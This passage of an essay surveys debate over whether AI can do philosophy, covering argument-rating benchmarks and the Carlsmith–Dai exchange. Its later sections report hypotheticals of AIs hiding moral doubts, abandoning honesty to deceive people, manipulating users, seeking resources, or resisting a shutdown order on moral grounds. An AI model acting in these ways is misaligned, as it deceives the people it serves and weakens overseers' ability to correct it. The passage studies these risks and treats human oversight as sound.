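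One commenter asked why, if philosophy is just another science, people understand it so much less well than the others. Logic and set theory give an imperfect formal account of mathematics, and Solomonoff induction gives one of science, but nothing remotely similar exists for philosophy. Another commenter thought the difference was that other sciences can settle their basic terms and move on. Geometers don't keep debating what a point is, whereas philosophers also have to study how people form categories. The reply was that every science uses words and concepts that might mislead it, so the difference is only one of degree.

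Dai could be right about training even if Williamson is right about how philosophers work. Mathematicians and philosophers both work mostly by thinking, but only mathematicians have proofs that a program can check. Developers need a signal of success that is reliable and easy to obtain, and subjects with similar methods may differ greatly in whether they provide one.

*Can AI do philosophy?*, by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, calls Shulman's plan for getting around this arguably the most promising one. Developers would build several superintelligent AIs, each with its own "epistemic constitution", a set of rules about how to reason. One might put a lot of weight on intuitions and another on simplicity. The developers would see which AI did best at forecasting, mathematics and physical science, where they can check the answers, and then ask it the philosophical questions.

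The plan works only if the checkable questions can tell the good constitutions from the bad ones. Suppose two of them come out like this:

| Rule for moral questions | Correct forecasts | Correct proofs | May the player shut down the game? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust intuitions about particular cases | 90% | 95% | No |
| Trust general principles | 90% | 95% | Yes |

The rules differ only in how they treat moral questions, so no forecast or proof will distinguish them. Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges that being right about morality may depend on starting with the right intuitions, and suggests combining the views of the best AIs and trusting them where they agree. But the AIs disagree here, and where they do agree, the cause might be a mistake in the human writing they all learned from.

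### Tests of models' philosophical skill

Language models can sound like philosophers. *From Text to Discovery* (2026) describes early studies in which GPT-3 produced texts comparable to those of professionals such as Daniel Dennett, and says the imitation was especially convincing to non-specialists. But this is little evidence that a model can tell a good argument from a bad one, which is what people would need it to do.

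Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, tried to test this without deciding any philosophical question. They asked experts to rate arguments instead of conclusions. People who disagree about whether utilitarianism is true can still agree that an objection about infinite amounts of happiness is nearly irrelevant to a defender of utilitarianism who was only talking about finite cases. The dataset contains 951 critiques of 442 short positions on subjects including ethics, decision theory, AI safety and politics. Experts rated each critique from 0 to 1 on qualities such as strength, correctness and clarity, and gave it an overall score.

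One of the positions is an argument meant to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". This is a mistake, because the premise only states what she believes. Three experts rated the critique's strength at 0, 0 and 0.1, but Claude Opus 4 rated it at 0.9. A better critique is that the second premise isn't purely factual, because saying that all her beliefs are true includes saying that people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do. All three experts gave that critique full marks for strength.

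To compare models, Cooper and colleagues looked at how each one ranked the critiques of the same position. If $h_i$ is the expert's overall score for critique $i$ and there are $N$ pairs of critiques, the error for that position is

$$E=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{pairs in the wrong order}}|h_i-h_j|.$$

Suppose the expert gives three critiques scores of 0, 0.3 and 1. A model that swaps the two weaker ones has an error of $0.3/3=0.1$, and one that reverses the whole order has an error of $(0.3+0.7+1)/3$, or about 0.67. Confusing a terrible critique with an excellent one therefore adds much more error than confusing two poor ones.

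More capable models generally did better, which is some support for Shah's expectation that philosophical skill would come along with other abilities. But letting a model reason at length before answering usually didn't help, even though models trained to reason this way had made rapid progress in mathematics and coding. That is closer to what Dai expected. However, Cooper and colleagues tested models from 2025 with a simple prompt, and they found that showing a model examples made it reason more thoroughly and avoid some of its mistakes.

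The scores mostly measure agreement with one careful philosopher, Emery Cooper, whose ratings of 946 of the critiques served as the standard for ranking the models. When experts disagreed strongly, they discussed the case and could add a revised rating, but some subjectivity remained. A model might also do well just by recognising the style of the critiques, because those written by models tend to be weak and the long ones written by the researchers are almost always strong.

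Collecting such ratings is also slow. An expert took 5 to 15 minutes to rate a short example. At 10 minutes each, the dataset's 1,458 ratings would take about 240 hours, and a developer might want millions of ratings.

*ArgBench* (2026) used 46 existing tasks to test five families of models on a wider range of skills, including finding the claims in a text and writing new arguments. Judging the quality of an argument was the hardest skill. Larger models did better, but size helped less with judging quality than with the other skills. Step-by-step reasoning was the best method for judging quality, unlike in the experiment by Cooper and colleagues, though the tasks and models were different. If models remain weak at judging quality, this matters for Dai's argument, because a model that writes well but judges poorly could produce many persuasive mistakes.

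Decision problems have payoffs that can be counted, which seems to make them easier to score, but people can agree on the payoffs and still disagree about the right choice. In Newcomb's problem, people who take one box leave with more money on average. A commenter on the Williamson post found it absurd that anyone could admit this and still defend taking both boxes. Others replied that defenders of two boxes have always known it, because it is practically part of the problem's statement. Some of these defenders think a perfectly predictable person has no free choice to make, so they only care about what to do if the predictor can be wrong about them. A test could fairly grade a model on what causal decision theory recommends, but if it gave marks for taking one box, it would measure whether the model agrees with the people who wrote the test.

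Law raises the same difficulty, because judges with the same statutes and precedents can reach different decisions if they hold different views of what law is. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark with one task on understanding such views and another on applying them to legal reasoning. Such tests can show whether a model reasons as a judge with a particular view would, but not which view a judge should have.

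Testing a model for consistency doesn't require knowing the correct answer. If a model approves of lying to protect a friend but condemns the same lie when the question is reworded, at least one of its answers is wrong, and experts can agree on this even if they disagree about lying. But a model that gave the same wrong answer every time would also pass. Bentham's Bulldog makes a similar point about superintelligence, which might become perfectly coherent and still be wrong because it had the wrong starting point.

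### Philosophy beside mathematics

If a model writes a mathematical proof in a formal language, a computer can check every step, so people don't have to rely on anyone's ratings. A mathematician who distrusts the model can still trust the proof, as long as she has checked that the formal statement matches the theorem she has in mind. The rapid progress in mathematics and coding that Cooper and colleagues describe came on tasks whose answers developers can verify.

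Bentham's Bulldog rates current models as somewhat worse at philosophy than doctoral students and better than most undergraduates. This is one blogger's impression and hard to compare with results in mathematics. Still, given the rapid progress in mathematics, it suggests that philosophy has fallen behind, as Dai expected, rather than pulled ahead, as Shah's tentative prediction implied. Shah was right, though, that a model trained largely on text could learn to write philosophy competently.

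It is unclear how far models lag in philosophy, because without a way to check philosophical answers, successes are also hard to recognise. If a model produced a correct theory of consciousness, philosophers might argue about it for decades without being able to confirm it. The evidence would look much the same whether models were bad at philosophy or good at it but unable to prove it. Dai's argument doesn't require models to be bad at philosophy, because people can't safely rely on advice if they can't tell that it's good.

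Some of the gap may also come from neglect. In *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* (2024), Dai compared AI's weakness at philosophy to image generators' earlier trouble drawing hands, and complained that more people were visibly working on the hands. Developers did improve the hands, so more effort might close that part of the gap fairly quickly. But mistakes in philosophy are harder to recognize than mistakes in a drawing of a hand.

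### Carlsmith's case for human-like philosophy

In January 2026, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, published the most detailed plan for this effort in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*. Like Dai, he sees philosophy as a way to extend concepts to unfamiliar cases. People begin with general principles and judgements about particular cases, and revise each to fit the other until they reach what philosophers call a reflective equilibrium. An AI would need to do this whenever its instructions didn't cover a situation. For example, an AI trained to be honest in ordinary conversations would still have to work out what honesty requires when it knows vastly more than the person it is talking to.

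Carlsmith says "human-like" because he isn't sure that there is a correct way to do philosophy. If people want to know whether they may use pigs in medical experiments, for example, there may be no single right way to extend their existing moral practices to pigs. They could still care a great deal about doing it their own way, even if they can't say exactly what that way is. Human-like philosophy is the kind that people would endorse on reflection, so teaching it to an AI might be more like raising the AI in a culture than teaching it physics. People may differ about what they would endorse. Carlsmith compares this to the question of whom an AI should be aligned to and doesn't try to settle either.

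He rejects the stronger claim that people must solve philosophy, or at least know how they would solve it, before they build powerful AI. He wants AI that follows instructions, doesn't go rogue, and helps civilisation take its next few steps well. Nobody needs a sophisticated theory to see that killing people or escaping from a laboratory is unacceptable. People also get philosophical questions wrong all the time without ruining the future, and an AI that is unsure can often ask. Whatever makes a case strange may also make it less important. For example, if someone who values life finds a self-copying pattern in a computer program, there may be no answer to whether it is alive.

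This last point is weaker for the evolving game. Its creatures are a strange case of life, but that is no reason to think their pain, if they feel any, would matter less than anyone else's.

Carlsmith thinks that some philosophical mistakes could be catastrophic, and his main example is manipulation. He believes people would, on reflection, care a lot about whether AIs were systematically manipulating them, yet they can't say exactly what manipulation is. Brainwashing clearly counts, but it is less clear whether an emotional speech does. An advanced AI would face such questions constantly because it would be far better at predicting its listeners than any advertiser or parent.

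The AI often couldn't ask for guidance, because the situation might be too complicated to explain or there might be no time. And if the AI knows that one description of the situation will lead its user to say yes and another will lead him to say no, it has to decide which is fair before it can ask. Carlsmith also mentions early decisions about settling space, and negotiations in which AIs with a bad decision theory could do lasting damage.

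He divides the task into capability and disposition. An AI has the capability if it can do philosophy that people would endorse, and the disposition if it reasons that way when it matters. He expects capability to come by default eventually, since an AI that is better than people at everything will also be better at human-like philosophy. The greater danger is that the AI will know how people would extend the concept of manipulation but use a different concept anyway. Its concept needn't match the human one perfectly, so long as it leads to safe behaviour in the cases that arise. But the cases where philosophy matters most tend to be subtle, and a small difference in the concept could change the answer.

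Carlsmith would postpone many questions. Developers would first build AIs that don't go rogue, then use them to study how to make later AIs more human-like. He worries that the problem of manipulation can't be postponed, because the AIs helping with that research would already be able to manipulate the researchers.

### How such an AI might learn, and Dai's reply

Carlsmith suggests training on the best human examples, especially of people applying principles to new situations in practice. He thinks these would be more useful than the theoretical arguments in most academic papers. Related skills might help too, including mathematics, law, forecasting and even poetry. Since people can often recognise better philosophy than they can write, expert ratings could take the AI somewhat beyond the best human examples. Debate and similar methods might take it further.

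Carlsmith also wants researchers to study what happens when AIs reflect on their own principles, by letting an AI revise its views, and perhaps modify itself, in a safely contained setting. Tools for examining a model's internal workings might show whether it reached its answer by reasoning that people trust. Researchers could use AI to help with all of this. He accepts that philosophy may be harder to evaluate than other work that lacks quick experiments. People who make five-year forecasts can at least practice by grading older ones, but ethics never provides such results, and even if philosophers later agree, they might be wrong.

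Bentham's Bulldog extends the idea of expert ratings. Philosophers would grade the first AIs, those AIs would grade slightly better ones, and so on. The graders would judge the quality of the reasoning rather than whether they agreed with the conclusion. This depends on each generation being able to recognise philosophy that is better than its own. If each step independently had a 95 per cent chance of going well, the chance of ten steps all going well would be only $0.95^{10}$, or about 60 per cent.

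In a Forethought podcast episode, Fin Moorhouse was sceptical that repeated self-evaluation would work well enough. The episode also covered the possibility that people might reject moral conclusions because they seem weird, and so lock in something mediocre. A grader in 1700 might well have marked down an argument for votes for women, however good the reasoning.

Dai replied to Carlsmith the day after the essay appeared. He welcomed the attention to the subject but thought the essay understated the difficulties. Human examples and ratings are slow and expensive to collect, and there is no further standard to check them against. If AIs became better than people at most things but stayed behind in philosophy, he thought it would probably be too late to stop. Human ratings are also an unsafe target for a superhuman optimiser, which may find whatever impresses the raters. Dai found the published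 results on debate and similar methods underwhelming, and expected these methods to face special problems in philosophy. An AI might also look competent without having learned all the important parts of human philosophy in time.

Dai's remaining objection was to the word "human-like". He argued that philosophers disagree so much, even within a single tradition, that many of them must be wrong. Developers could train an AI on their own tradition and impose it on everyone else, or try to reproduce the whole range of human philosophies or some compromise between them. Dai found none of these options acceptable. Forethought's 2026 interview with him covered the related question of whether a good future requires people to converge in philosophy or whether well-designed institutions would be enough. Another commenter on Carlsmith's essay warned against building reflective equilibrium into the definition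 of human-like philosophy, because some philosophers reject that method too.

The two men disagree most about capability. Carlsmith's argument that AI will be capable of philosophy is sound for an AI that is better than people at everything. Dai is worried about an earlier AI that is better at almost everything except philosophy, and Carlsmith himself says that the timing of the capability may matter. Dai later noticed that such AIs might help bring about a pause if they realised they were bad at philosophy and understood what this meant for the world. He expected them to lack this insight by default, but thought it might be somewhat easier to give them than philosophical competence.

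### Whether alignment training damages philosophical honesty

Carlsmith mentioned in a footnote that an AI committed to honesty might reflect, decide that honesty is a mistake, and start to deceive people. Developers would want to prevent this through training. Dai had argued in December 2025 that such training might make an AI worse at philosophy.

Dai's argument starts from the fact that nobody has settled what values are. Some philosophers think that moral truths exist independently of what anyone wants. If they are correct, an AI should perhaps do what is moral even when people want something immoral. On another theory, an agent's real values are whatever it would arrive at after ideal reflection, so an AI might have real values of its own that differ from ours. Dai thought a good philosopher should take such views seriously. But an AI that does so can't be certain that it ought to serve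 people, and developers who want a perfectly aligned AI are asking for something close to that certainty.

Suppose an owner tells an AI to shut down the evolving game, and the AI thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that this would be murder. If its trainers reward it for obeying cheerfully and penalise it for raising the doubt, it may learn to stop considering the question. Dai thought it might become convinced that there are no moral truths, since that belief is the easiest to reconcile with obedience. Or it might profess uncertainty about ethics in general but never apply it to its own values, which could distort its reasoning about the values of AI. He also feared that it might hide its doubt.

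Dai saw a similar conflict with corrigibility. People are often wrong about important things, and a corrigible AI would have to accept their corrections even when it understood the subject better. He also thought a wise person uncertain about morality should try to keep her options open, gathering useful resources and avoiding moral disasters until she knows more. An AI that reasoned the same way might seek resources of its own. Apart from a lasting pause, his main hope had been AIs that are both aligned and good at philosophy. These problems had lowered that hope, though he wasn't sure by how much.

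One commenter objected that Dai was imagining a single agent with its own point of view. Developers could instead build one system that does philosophical research without applying it to itself, another that uses that research to plan on behalf of people or institutions, and simple tools that follow instructions. The commenter wasn't sure whether the conflict would reappear in this arrangement. It would at least let the research system follow any argument to its conclusion, because its conclusions wouldn't change its behavior. The people and planning systems that used those conclusions would still have to judge them. Another reader asked why alignment would require certainty, since an aligned AI could presumably admit that some moral uncertainty is unavoidable.

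Anthropic takes roughly this second position in its January 2026 constitution for Claude. The company asks Claude to spread its confidence across different ethical views instead of adopting one framework, and to approach moral questions with the humility it would bring to open questions of fact. For now, Anthropic also wants Claude to give very high priority to not undermining human oversight, even if Claude's own ethical reasoning seems to favor undermining it. These requests are consistent, because an AI that is unsure of its own philosophy has a good reason to let people check it.

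That answers Dai's claim that uncertainty is incompatible with alignment, at least for behaviour. It doesn't answer his worry about training, because an AI can learn to express the approved amount of doubt just as it can learn to express none. Cooper and colleagues, who consider questioning widely accepted ideas an essential philosophical skill, likewise note that safety training could make models worse at it. Researchers could test whether such training changes a model's judgement of arguments by having it rate the same critiques before and after, though a model that had learned to hide its doubts might also hide them in the test.
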